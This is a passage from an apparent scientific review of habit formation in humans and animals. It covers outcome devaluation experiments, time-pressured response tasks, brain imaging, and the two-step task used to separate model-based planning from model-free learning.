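De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, with 304 people in total. In two of them, people learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to one wrist or a loud noise in one ear. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes or removed the earpiece on one side, so there was nothing left to avoid there. Another experiment used the slips-of-action task, in which people learn which key earns a coin for each of several symbols. They are then told that some coins now lose them points, and they must not press a key when the symbols for those coins appear. The other two experiments repeated the snack task, in New York and Amsterdam.

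The table gives a Bayes factor for each experiment. This number compares how well the results fit two models, one in which extra training changes the effect of devaluation and one in which it does not. A value of 1 favours neither model.

| Experiment | People | Shorter and longer training | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 against a training effect |
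| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 1.4 for a training effect |
| Slips of action | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per symbol | 4.0 against |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | One day or three days | 4.0 against |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | One day or three days | 3.7 against |

Devaluation changed behaviour in all five experiments. In the shock experiment, for example, people cut their responses by 74% on the side that was now safe and by 2% on the other. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training. People given 48 trials per signal were less sensitive to devaluation than those given four, but people given 96 were not, so sensitivity did not fall steadily with practice.

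The two snack experiments are the most direct test of the 2009 result. The three-day groups pressed about five times as often during training as the one-day groups, but both cut their pressing for the devalued snack by similar amounts. The procedure differed slightly from the original. De Wit and colleagues reminded people each day that they could stop pressing if they did not want more food, while Tricomi and colleagues gave this instruction only on the first day. The daily reminder may have kept the new three-day groups goal-directed. The timing of the instruction may also explain the original result, because the one-day group in 2009 took the test on the day they heard the instruction and the three-day group took it two days later.

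De Wit and colleagues also tested people outside a scanner, which may have mattered because the noise and stress of scanning might encourage habits. Gera and colleagues (2023) addressed this objection by repeating the snack task in a scanner. Pool and colleagues repeated it at several sites and registered their analysis plan in advance. Both teams found that devaluation reduced pressing about equally after one day and after three.

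Other methods have also failed to show that training makes people's behavior more habitual. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, contingency degradation revealed no habit after three days of training. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, a fivefold increase in training within one session did not make avoidance more habitual.

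These failures matter for research on mental disorders. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding after devaluation. Researchers have taken this as a sign of strong habits, but weak goal-directed control would have the same effect. In one slips-of-action study that de Wit and colleagues cite, patients' errors were related to how well they knew which response led to which outcome, not to how well they had learned which response went with each symbol. If the amount of practice does not affect scores on the test even in healthy people, a patient's poor score is weak evidence of an overactive habit system.

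### Fast habits or food that people still wanted

Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues also looked at individual participants, using cluster analysis to group people with similar scores. They found that most people in both training groups had barely adjusted their pressing after devaluation. They concluded that the task produces habits within a single day, so two more days of training could add little. Pool and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis. They also reported that people with more stress-related negative feelings were more likely to keep pressing.

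Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose instead that many of these people kept pressing because they still wanted the snack. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings during the test, and they may have wanted the food for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or in a hurry. Others may have pressed out of boredom. In each case the pressing would be goal-directed.

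They also argue that even if one day of practice creates a habit, three days should create a stronger one, and a good test should detect the difference. This argument is not decisive, because it assumes that habits grow gradually, which the experiments were meant to test.

Experiments on cues and rewards give more direct support to the idea that people still wanted the snack. In these experiments, people learn that a symbol goes with a reward, and separately that pressing a key earns the same reward. The symbol later makes them press that key more, although they have never practised the two together. *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which this effect persisted after people had eaten their fill of the food, as if the response were habitual. In another study, Eder and Dignath made lemonade taste bad. The lemonade cue no longer increased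 key presses when people had to drink the lemonade straight after the test, but it still did when they would drink it later. People could therefore look habitual or goal-directed depending on when they expected to drink it.

### Replacing food with money

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested their explanation by adapting the snack task to use money. Participants pressed keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same, and could earn up to €15. The researchers excluded 16 of the 123 students who finished because those students had not learned which image went with which reward. Of the remaining 107, 55 had trained for two blocks on one day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days. After training, participants read that every gold bar would now reduce their earnings. This gave everyone the same reason to avoid gold, while diamonds kept their value.

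The researchers measured how far each person adjusted with an index:

adjustment = (change in pressing for diamonds) − (change in pressing for gold)

Each change is the rate of pressing in the test minus the rate at the end of training. Someone who keeps pressing four times a second for diamonds but drops from four to one for gold scores 0 − (−3), or 3. Someone who presses for both as often as before scores 0.

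Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that the amount of training would make no difference, and they found no reliable difference (p = 0.17). The Bayes factor was only 1.6 in favour of no effect, so this result would be weak evidence without the earlier failures. They had also preregistered that the cluster analysis would find a single, goal-directed group, but it found two groups, 71 people who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less. Most of the 36 still scored above zero, and the smaller group's average was similar to that of the people whom the earlier snack studies had classed as sensitive to devaluation.

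Practice also seemed to make people more goal-directed. The low-adjustment group included 24 of the 55 people with one day of training (44%) but only 12 of the 52 with three days (23%). This fits poorly with the claim that one day had already produced habits at full strength. But the index may explain part of the difference, because people who pressed very little during training could not reduce their pressing much. Some people in the low-adjustment group had not pressed for gold even once during the test. The three-day group pressed more during training, so they could reduce their pressing by more.

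The researchers found the link between weak devaluation and apparent habit in analyses they had not preregistered. Participants rated gold and diamonds between the message and the test, and those who rated them more alike adjusted their pressing less, with a rank correlation of 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers then reanalysed the earlier snack data. People adjusted less if their liking for the devalued snack had fallen less relative to the other snack, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. The drop in a person's hunger was not correlated with how much they adjusted in either dataset.

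These correlations support the explanation but leave most of the variation between people unexplained. Even the low-adjustment group rated gold far below diamonds, so few of them can have simply wanted more gold. People who paid little attention might also have both rated and pressed carelessly, without one causing the other.

The comparison with food has a similar weakness, because no group in the new experiment earned snacks and ate them to satiety. The smaller number of apparent habits could come from better devaluation, the use of money, or an explicit message that prompted people to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that the tasks that do show stronger habits after more training also use explicit instructions. Their preregistered analysis of questionnaires showed no relation between stress and continued pressing.

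### Limiting the time to respond

Even with better devaluation, a task would not reveal a habit if people had time to stop themselves. The snack and money tasks give them that time because they press at their own pace. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) removed it with a forced-response task, in which they controlled how long people had between seeing an image and having to respond. People learned the correct response to each of four images, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of them.

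After the rule changed, people mistakenly gave the old response more often if they had practiced it for four days rather than one session, but only when they had little time to prepare. With more time, the effect of practice disappeared. So they knew the new rule and could follow it, but the old response was ready sooner.

*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* estimates the timing of a similar effect. People learned two sets of responses and had to switch between them. When they responded after about 0.5 to 1 second, those with more practice were more biased towards the set they had practised most. The bias was largely gone when they responded after 2.5 to 3 seconds. If long practice had only tired people or weakened their goal-directed control, the bias should have remained at the longer times.

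Luque and colleagues measured the delay when people successfully replace a practised response, using a method described in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (Michiels, Man and colleagues, 2026). People trained for up to three days and had 500 milliseconds to respond. The experimenters then devalued the outcome of the practised response, so people had to make a different response to earn something of value. The extra time this takes is called the switch cost. It was larger for responses people had practised more, and an independent preregistered study has replicated the result. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, training affected switch costs only under time pressure.

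Michiels and colleagues used a version with a 600-millisecond time limit. Participants chose which of two aliens to feed with a cookie. For each of four cookies, feeding one alien earned gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, and feeding the other earned a coin worth 5. Two of the cookies appeared about three and a half times as often as the others during training. When gold became worthless, participants had to switch aliens for the cookies that had earned it, so that they got the 5 points instead. Compared with training, switching slowed participants and reduced their accuracy more for the cookies that had appeared more often.

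Part of this loss in performance may come from the way the researchers calculated it. People were faster and more accurate with the frequent cookies during training, so they had more of an advantage to lose when the rule changed. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that animal researchers use a stricter standard, which requires performance to be worse after long training than after short training, but they argue that losing the advantage is enough to show a habit. The lost advantage does show that practice no longer helped, but it is weaker evidence that practice made performance worse.

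*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) studied habits that can help as well as hinder. Sixty people took part online over two days. A target appeared in one of four positions, and participants had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions, which participants were not told about. In the other blocks, the order was random.

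On 15% of trials, two targets appeared and participants could choose either one. One target had an 80% chance of earning a point and the other a 20% chance, and participants knew which positions were better. In the repeating blocks, one of the two targets was always the next step in the sequence, so the habit led to the better target on some trials (congruent) and the worse one on others (incongruent).

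People chose the better target on about 85% of these trials. They did so most often on congruent trials, less often in random blocks and least often on incongruent trials. On trials with one target, the sequence made them about 10 milliseconds faster. People who gained more speed from the sequence also showed a larger gap between congruent and incongruent trials in how often they chose the better target, with a correlation of 0.65. The speed gain and the choices therefore seem to reflect the same learned sequence.

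Wagner and colleagues then asked whether people prepare the habitual response before the targets appear. They used a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up from a starting point until it reaches the boundary for one of two responses. A starting point closer to one boundary represents a response the person has already partly prepared. On congruent trials, the starting point moved towards the better target. On incongruent trials, it did not move reliably towards either target, but evidence for the better one built up more slowly.

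The researchers interpret this slower build-up as a sign that people were suppressing the habit. About half of the participants were fitted better by a model in which the habit's influence changed when it conflicted with the goal. The reaction times are less clear, because the paper describes responses on incongruent trials as slower than in random blocks, but the differences it reports imply that they were about 3 milliseconds faster. The study was not preregistered. The researchers also never devalued a reward, so the study gives more direct evidence that a practised sequence affects choice than that people were insensitive to an outcome's value.

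### Imaging studies from 2025 and 2026

Brain imaging could show whether practice builds a habit that people then suppress. Michiels and colleagues scanned people during the cookie task and analysed data from 28 of them. During training, the frequent cookies produced more activity in the posterior putamen and in areas involved in touch and movement. The rarer cookies produced more activity in the caudate (the human counterpart of the dorsomedial striatum) and in parts of the prefrontal cortex. This pattern matches the division between habitual and goal-directed regions in rats.

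The evidence that putamen activity causes the switch cost is weaker. People with more activity in the left posterior putamen during training had larger switch costs later, with a correlation of 0.48. But the researchers tested more than 25 regions, and no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. When people had to switch away from a well-practised response, the scans showed no extra activity in the striatum.

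In a second experiment, with 25 people in the analysis, Michiels and colleagues used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in the left premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements and connects to the putamen. Accuracy improved during both training and devaluation, for frequent and rare cookies. A treatment that weakened only habits should have helped most when people had to abandon a well-practised response. The researchers accept that the general improvement could instead come from a change in attention or motivation.

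*Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, a larger study, analysed brain scans from 199 people, including psychiatric patients. Patterns of activity in the left posterior putamen during initial learning predicted whether a person would later look habitual or goal-directed in a devaluation test. The prediction held across separate groups of healthy people and patients.

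This result shows that people who persist after devaluation differ from others beforehand, so a failed devaluation is unlikely to fully explain their behaviour. But it does not show that practice creates the difference, because the patterns were already present early in learning. They could reflect a tendency to form habits quickly, or to learn little about which response brings which outcome.

Eder and colleagues looked for signs that the brain suppresses a habit after devaluation. They trained 41 people with invented currencies, each of which had its own symbol and a key that earned it. At first, each symbol increased pressing of the key for its currency. After the researchers made one currency worthless, its symbol no longer had this effect.

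The researchers had preregistered the prediction that this symbol would now produce more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which some theories link to the decision to exert mental control. Instead, activity fell there and in the putamen. The symbol seems to have lost its influence because people took the currency's new value into account, with no sign of extra effort to hold back a response. However, the participants had never practised pressing the keys while the symbols were on the screen, so the result may not apply to habits that form through long practice.

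### Overridden habits or no habits

The forced-response results are the best evidence that people can acquire a habitual response and usually override it. Long practice makes people give the old response more often when they have little time, but they still respond accurately when they have more. We would not expect this pattern if practice had created no habit. Switch costs also fit this account, since people make the correct new response but take longer to do it. *Avoidance habit learning in adolescents and young women with anorexia nervosa* likewise found conflict between old and new responses in reaction times but not in errors.

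Time pressure alone was evidently not enough to bring out a habit, so people in the snack experiments were not necessarily suppressing one. After the usual test, De Wit and colleagues gave their Amsterdam participants another in which each image stayed on the screen for only 800 milliseconds. People pressed about 22 times in 27 trials for the snack they preferred and fewer than 3 times in 27 for the other, with no difference between one and three days of training. In the slips-of-action experiment, each symbol also appeared for just one second, and practice had no effect.

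The kind of response a test requires may explain the difference. In the snack test, people only need to refrain from pressing, while in the forced-response and switching tasks they must replace one response with another. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, Du and Haith (2025) found that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more readily than starting it. A test of whether people can hold back a response might therefore miss a habit that would interfere with choosing a different one.

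Laboratory training may also be too short to produce habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which everyday habits took 18 to 254 days to form, with an average of 66. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* adds that laboratories fit practice into a few sessions, away from the surroundings in which everyday habits form. However, *The degraded contingency test* cites evidence that training for weeks instead of days makes habits hardly any stronger.

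In tasks where people must quickly replace one well-practised response with another, the evidence supports the idea that they prepare the old response but usually override it. For free key-pressing, it is just as plausible that three days of training create no habit, or one too weak to affect behaviour. To decide between these possibilities, researchers could train people on the snack or money task, check that each person no longer wants one outcome, and then give them very little time to choose a different key.

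## The two-step task and what it measures

A devaluation test changes the value of a reward once and gives one brief measurement per person. In the two-step task, the values keep changing, so researchers can look for signs of planning across about 200 choices per person. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the task to separate model-based from model-free choice (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011), and many laboratories have since adopted it.

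### How the task works

On each trial, a person first chooses between two options. The choice leads to one of two second-stage states, each with its own colour. Option 1 leads to state A on 70% of trials (the common transition) and to state B on 30% (the rare transition). For option 2, the percentages are reversed. In either state, the person then chooses between two further options, and this second choice wins money or nothing.

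The transition probabilities stay the same throughout, but each of the four second-stage options has its own probability of reward, which drifts at random between 25% and 75%. People therefore have to keep learning which state is currently worth reaching. Daw and colleagues told participants that each first-stage option led mainly to one state, but did not tell them which one.

The two strategies respond differently to a reward after a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses option 1, lands in state B, where that option rarely leads, and wins. Model-free learning makes option 1 more attractive because choosing it ended in a reward. A planner learns that state B is good and should therefore be more likely to switch to option 2, which leads there more reliably. When a reward follows a common transition, both strategies favor repeating the choice, since the option that led to the reward is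 also the best way back to it.

Researchers measure how often people stay, meaning they repeat their first-stage choice from the previous trial. In a simple model-free learner, staying depends on whether the last trial brought a reward, regardless of the transition. In a planner, a reward encourages staying after a common transition and switching after a rare one. This is a statistical interaction, because the effect of reward depends on the transition.

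### One trial in numbers

This example uses a single value for each second-stage state to keep the arithmetic short. In the full task, the planner uses the value of the better option in each state. All values start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. The person chooses option 1, a rare transition leads to state B, and the person receives a reward of 1 there.

The value of state B rises by half of the prediction error, from 0.5 to 0.75, while state A stays at 0.5. The planner combines these values with the transition probabilities:

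Option 1: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Option 2: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

A model-free learner that credits the chosen option directly with the reward raises the value of option 1 from 0.5 to 0.75. Option 2 stays at 0.5 because the person did not choose it. The planner now favours option 2, while the model-free learner favours option 1.

Daw and colleagues allowed for people who use both strategies by giving each option a weighted average of its two values:

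value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a purely model-free learner. In the example, option 1 is worth 0.75 − 0.175w and option 2 is worth 0.5 + 0.175w. The two are equal when w is 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. The person should prefer to switch to option 2 if w is above that value and to stay with option 1 if it is below.

A person's choices can still show planning when their weight is well below 0.71. In the hybrid model, choice is partly random, and people choose the better option more often when the difference in value is larger. The table gives the value of option 1 minus that of option 2 after each possible event, starting from 0.5 each time. The last column uses a weight of 0.39.

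| After choosing option 1 | Planner | Model-free learner | Mixture, w = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.19 |
| Rare transition, reward | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.11 |
| Common transition, no reward | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Rare transition, no reward | +0.10 | −0.25 | −0.11 |

The mixed learner tends to repeat its first-stage choice after any reward, but more often when the reward followed a common transition. A person who combines the strategies should therefore show both an overall effect of reward and an interaction between reward and transition type.

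The model-free part has another setting, λ (lambda), which controls how much the final reward directly changes the value of the first choice. At λ = 1, as in the example, the reward changes that value directly. At λ = 0, the value is updated only from the stored value of the second-stage state. State B was still worth 0.5 when the person arrived, so option 1 would not change on this trial. At λ = 0.57, the median that Daw and colleagues estimated, option 1 would rise to about 0.64 and the switching point would fall from 0.71 to 0.59.

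### The results of 2011

Seventeen people each did 201 trials in a brain scanner. They repeated first-stage choices more often after a reward, and this effect was stronger after common transitions than after rare ones. Simple model-free learning predicts the effect of reward but not its dependence on the type of transition. The results varied considerably between people, with a positive effect of reward in 14 of the 17 and a stronger effect after common transitions in 10.

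The median model-based weight was 0.39, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.29 to 0.59. A mixture of the two strategies explained the group's choices better than either strategy alone. Participants did not become more habitual as the session went on. Daw and colleagues had expected this, because constantly changing rewards should keep the balance between the strategies roughly steady.

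Activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, follows reward prediction errors, and most researchers assumed these errors were model-free. The scans tested this assumption. If it was right, the activity should not depend on the transitions, even in people whose choices did.

Daw and colleagues calculated the model-free prediction error at each step, and how much the error would differ if the predictions had come from planning. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the model-free error, but adding this difference improved the fit. The model-based share of the signal was also larger in people whose choices relied more on planning. In the right ventral striatum, this reliance accounted for about 28% of the variation in that share between people.

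These findings count against a model-free system that learns in complete isolation from planning. But the correlation comes from only 17 people, and a second analysis of activity at the start of each trial found no reliable model-based effect on average. The scanner also cannot isolate dopamine, so, as Daw and colleagues point out, the model-free part of the signal could come from dopamine and the model-based part from another source.

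### Weak planning and compulsivity

In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) used the task to test whether compulsive behaviour goes with weak goal-directed control. People recruited online from the general population did the task and filled in questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms. The researchers used the interaction between reward and transition as their main measure of planning, and controlled for age, gender and IQ.

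In the first sample of 548 people, those who reported more symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) planned less. An increase of one standard deviation in symptoms was associated with a 14% reduction in planning, though this only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). A second sample of 1,413 people showed the same pattern. People who reported more symptoms of eating disorders, alcohol addiction or impulsivity also planned less, but planning was not reliably related to depression, apathy or anxiety.

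Answers to many of the questionnaires overlapped, so Gillan and colleagues grouped the 209 questions by how people's answers varied together. They found three dimensions, which they called anxious-depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the compulsive dimension planned 17% less on average, a stronger relation than for any single questionnaire. Neither of the other dimensions predicted less planning.

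The study links compulsivity to weak planning. It gives no evidence of unusually strong model-free learning, because the model-free measure was unrelated to any of the symptoms. A review, *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, suggests that weak planning may leave people more dependent on habits they already have. That could be true even if their habits were no stronger than other people's.

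Weaker goal-directed planning seems to be more closely related to compulsive symptoms than to diagnosis. *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* studied 285 patients with OCD, generalized anxiety disorder or both. An OCD diagnosis was not associated with weaker planning, but a high compulsivity score was, whatever the diagnosis.

Neither study shows that weak planning causes compulsions. In Gillan and colleagues' samples, older people planned less but reported fewer symptoms of every kind, so weak planning cannot be enough to cause them by itself. Motivation may also explain part of the results. Planning was weaker in people who agreed with statements such as "I do not like puzzles", and some of them may have put less effort into the task. However, participants had to pass a short test of the rules before starting, which should have excluded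 the most careless.

### Recordings from single neurons

A scanner averages the activity of very large numbers of neurons, so it cannot show whether the same cells carry both kinds of value. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026) recorded individual neurons while two macaques did a version of the task with high, medium and low rewards. The value of each second-stage option could change every five to nine trials. In simulations of this version, a planner earned about 4.5% more than a model-free learner. Both monkeys' choices showed a mixture of the two strategies, mostly planning.

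The researchers recorded 240 neurons in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the frontal lobe, and 187 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lobe's outer surface. They recorded another 115 in the caudate and 119 in the putamen, which are both parts of the striatum.

Neurons in all four regions responded to rewards and to whether a transition was common or rare, and both signals were strongest in the cingulate cortex. Many cingulate neurons also tracked the model-based value of the first-stage options, and many tracked the model-free value. The model-based signal began 280 milliseconds before the options appeared, as if the monkeys were already preparing their choice. The model-free signal began 170 milliseconds after they appeared.

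The caudate also carried model-based values, and its signals for the two options reversed after a rare transition. In both the caudate and the putamen, firing rose with the current reward and fell with the previous one, as a reward prediction error does, because earlier rewards raise the prediction. Miranda and colleagues found the clearest model-free signals in the putamen, which fits the link between habit and the dorsolateral striatum, the putamen's counterpart in rats.

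The regions differed only in degree. When the researchers pooled the neurons in each region, all four regions carried signals for both kinds of value. This agrees with the mixed signal that Daw and colleagues found in people. However, the study covers two animals, and recordings alone cannot show that a region's activity causes planning.

Some of the signals also have more than one explanation. The response to a rare transition resembled the response to a small reward. Miranda and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the monkeys knew the structure of the task. But a model-free learner also stores a value for each second-stage state, and a rare transition usually leads to the worse one. The learner would therefore have a negative prediction error on arrival, even without knowing the transition probabilities.

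### Model-free learners that resemble planners

The usual analysis assumes that an interaction between reward and transition is a sign of planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) tested this assumption in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* They simulated agents, programs that play the task by a known strategy, and analysed their choices as if they had come from people.

They first found that planning brings no advantage in the original task. With the best possible settings, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a model-free agent on 55.8%. Neither did reliably better than an agent that made its first choice at random and learned only about the second. Animals are unlikely to make the effort to plan for so little gain, so researchers have reason to change the task before using it with them.

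Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a reduced version of the task. Common transitions occurred on 80% of trials, and each second-stage state had only one option. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner now won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%. But the model-free agent also showed a clear interaction, even though it ignored transitions when updating its values.

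The false signal came from what the agent had learned before each trial. When it strongly preferred one option, that option was usually the one that commonly led to the better state. Choosing it therefore tended to produce rewards after common transitions and no reward after rare ones. A planner would stay after either of these outcomes, but this agent stayed because it already preferred the option.

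Researchers can easily correct this error by including in the analysis whether the previous choice was correct. The error is very small in the original task, and Akam and colleagues did not think it affected the existing human studies. Modified versions need more care because relatively small changes to the design can make a purely model-free agent produce the interaction, as Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) also showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*.

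A more serious problem arises if an animal learns rules that link the end of one trial to the start of the next. One simulated agent, called reward-as-cue, learned four such rules by model-free learning:

- After a reward in state A, choose option 1.
- After a reward in state B, choose option 2.
- After no reward in state A, choose option 2.
- After no reward in state B, choose option 1.

These rules produce a strong interaction and keep working when the better state changes. But they are habits, because the last outcome serves as the stimulus for the next choice and the agent never considers where an option will lead. Researchers can distinguish this agent from a planner by testing whether trials before the most recent one affect its choices, since a planner's choices reflect several earlier trials.

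The latent-state agent is harder to detect. It uses the results of many trials to estimate which state is currently richer, then chooses the option that goes with that estimate. Its choices looked much like a planner's even over several trials, and in the reduced task it earned about as much. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by checking which model fitted the choices better, but they had 100,000 simulated trials for each agent, while a person usually does about 200.

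Akam and colleagues doubted that most human results come from such strategies. People do few trials and learn the task's structure from instructions, while an animal would need long experience of the changing rewards to discover the rules. Extended practice may change this. A demanding second task normally interferes with planning in the two-step task, but after substantial extra training, people's choices still look model-based even when they do both tasks at once. Akam and colleagues suggest that practice may have replaced planning with a learned set of responses.

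The same concern applies to trained monkeys. In Miranda and colleagues' experiment, the transition probabilities never changed, so the animals could have learned rules for which first-stage option to choose after a reward in each state. Neural signals that fit model-based values might partly reflect these rules.

Researchers can make the rules useless by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that the common ones become rare. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used such a task. A reward in state B no longer always favours option 2, because option 1 may now be more likely to lead there. A planner can adjust by learning the new transitions.

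### Planners that resemble model-free learners

Model-based planning can also be mistaken for model-free control. Feher da Silva and Hare argued in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020) that the apparent model-free influence in people comes largely from planning with a mistaken idea of how the task works.

In some experiments, people did the two-step task with a story that explained the rare transitions, about either a magic carpet or a spaceship. With these instructions, their choices were mainly model-based. A poster on the experiments, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), compares the estimated weights with those from versions that used abstract symbols and no story. The data for one of those abstract versions, the Kool version, came from 206 people who had done the task for *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*

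| Version of the task | People | Median model-based weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original, abstract symbols | 17 | 0.39 |
| Kool version, abstract symbols | 206 | 0.27 |
| Stories (magic carpet and spaceship) | 45 in two groups | 0.76 and 0.79 |

Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated planners with wrong beliefs. One type believed that choosing a particular first-stage symbol halved the chance of winning. Another learned more from common transitions (learning rate 0.8) than from rare ones (0.2), as someone might who dismissed rare transitions as accidents. The standard analyses classified both as mixtures of planning and model-free learning.

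The worked example shows why the second type looks model-free. If all values start at 0.5 and option 1 leads to a reward after a common transition, the value of state A rises to 0.9 and the planner prefers option 1 by 0.16. If the reward instead follows a rare transition, the value of state B rises only to 0.6 and the planner prefers option 2 by 0.04. On average across the two kinds of transition, a reward makes option 1 more attractive by 0.06. Every value here comes from planning, yet the result is an overall effect of reward, which is supposed to indicate model-free learning.

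A further test used the spaceship version, in which different first-stage pictures could have the same meaning. A simple model-free learner stores a separate value for each picture, so a reward after one picture should not affect the next choice if a different picture appears. But rewards affected people's choices about as much when the picture changed as when it stayed the same. The remaining effect of reward in this version therefore probably did not come from simple model-free learning.

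Clear instructions may not always remove the effect. Other researchers gave the magic-carpet version to 59 students and, in a preregistered analysis, found a mixture of the two strategies. The model-based weight was lower than in the first magic-carpet experiment, and excluding students who answered any question about the task wrongly made little difference. But the questions may have missed subtler mistakes, such as underweighting rare transitions, so these students could have been planning with an inaccurate model.

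The same researchers asked another 59 students to do the task with each option always in the same place. The overall effect of reward was larger in this group, which suggests that people may partly learn to make a particular movement in response to a particular symbol. The evidence is weak, because the difference was only just significant in a one-sided test and the estimated weight w barely changed. But the symbols in the usual task change sides from trial to trial, which may prevent the consistent pairing of stimulus and movement that many habits depend on.

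### Strategies that the mixture leaves out

Both objections concern people or animals whose strategy is missing from the standard model. A fitted weight always falls somewhere between planning and model-free learning, even if a person does something else. Feher da Silva and Hare found signs of such a strategy in their own data. When they looked at how the previous four trials affected choices, the best-fitting hybrid model's choices differed substantially from people's.

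In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) inferred the strategy from the data. A recurrent neural network carries information from one trial to the next in a set of units. The researchers trained very small networks to predict an individual's choices, rather than using reward to train them to do the task. Each unit holds one changing quantity, like a stored value in a reinforcement-learning model, but training determines how events change it.

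One of Ji-An and colleagues' datasets came from the original two-step task and covered 1,961 people, the same number as Gillan and colleagues' two samples combined. Each person had done too few trials to train a network well, so Ji-An's team trained a large network on everyone's choices and then trained a small one for each person to match the large network's predictions.

Networks with two to four units predicted people's choices better than every established model with the same number of changing quantities, including model-based, model-free and Bayesian models. Networks with 5 to 20 units did best. Across the tasks studied, the networks revealed features that standard models leave out, such as varying learning rates and a tendency to repeat choices that depends on the person's current preference.

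The small networks have many more adjustable settings than the standard models, so they could have fit chance patterns. The researchers guarded against this by testing predictions on trials they had not used for training. The networks' better predictions show that the standard models are incomplete. People could still be planning, because a planner who also tends to repeat choices or learns at a varying rate would depart from the standard models too.

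### Agreement with devaluation tests

If the two-step task measures goal-directed and habitual control, its scores should predict how people respond to outcome devaluation. Gillan and colleagues report from earlier work that people who planned less in the task, as measured by the model-based score, were more likely to keep responding for a devalued outcome. The model-free score did not predict their response to devaluation.

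The speed of model-free learning in the task may explain why. In the 2011 experiment, the median learning rate for the first choice was 0.54. At that rate, a reward keeps less than 5% of its initial influence on an option's value after four more updates. Habits are thought to form far more slowly. The model-free score therefore mostly reflects how strongly people react to recent rewards, which could vary independently of how readily they form habits.

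The missing relation could also be due to a weakness in the devaluation test. Attempts to produce habits in people with such tests have often failed, and researchers could not use a test that barely detects habits to show that another measure predicts them.

The relation between model-based scores and devaluation is also ambiguous. Both tests require people to understand instructions, remember which action leads where and make an effort to use that knowledge. People with more general ability or motivation could therefore do well on both, even if the two tests required different kinds of computation. Gillan and colleagues did find that people with higher IQs had higher model-based scores.

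The model-based score is a reasonable measure of how well someone plans in a task they understand, if the task's design rules out learned strategies that imitate planning. A low score can come from confusion or lack of effort, and it does not show that a person has strong habits. Gillan and colleagues call for a separate computational measure of how readily people form stimulus-response associations.

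## What a habit stores

Researchers need to know what practice leaves in memory to measure how readily people form stimulus-response associations. One theory is that a habit is a cached value learned from reward. Another is that it is only a link between a situation and an action, which strengthens whenever the animal repeats the action in that situation. Everyday behaviour rarely distinguishes the two theories, because animals mostly repeat actions that have brought them reward.

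### The case for cached values

Cached values can explain why overtrained rats may keep pressing after devaluation, because devaluation alone does not change the stored value. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* adds that, in both model-free learning and classic habit theory, an animal has to perform an action itself to begin forming a habit, whereas in classical conditioning it learns more passively.

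The physiological evidence that habits store cached values is that dopamine activity in several species resembles a reward prediction error. But Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that this argument assumes dopamine signals only errors about value.

Costa and colleagues tested this assumption by giving rats pairs of neutral cues without food. They recorded dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum and the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. The first cue in each pair predicted the second, and in both regions the response to the second cue declined more than the response to the first. When the researchers reversed the order for another five rats, the accumbens response to the previously predicted cues returned immediately. Dopamine can therefore signal errors in predicting which event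 follows another, so a dopamine error signal alone does not show that the brain is updating a cached value.

### The objection from reward

A cached value still depends on whether a reward comes. If pressing starts to delay food instead of producing it, a model-free learner should learn that doing nothing is now better, yet habitual animals resist such changes. Collingwood (2025) describes this problem in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*.

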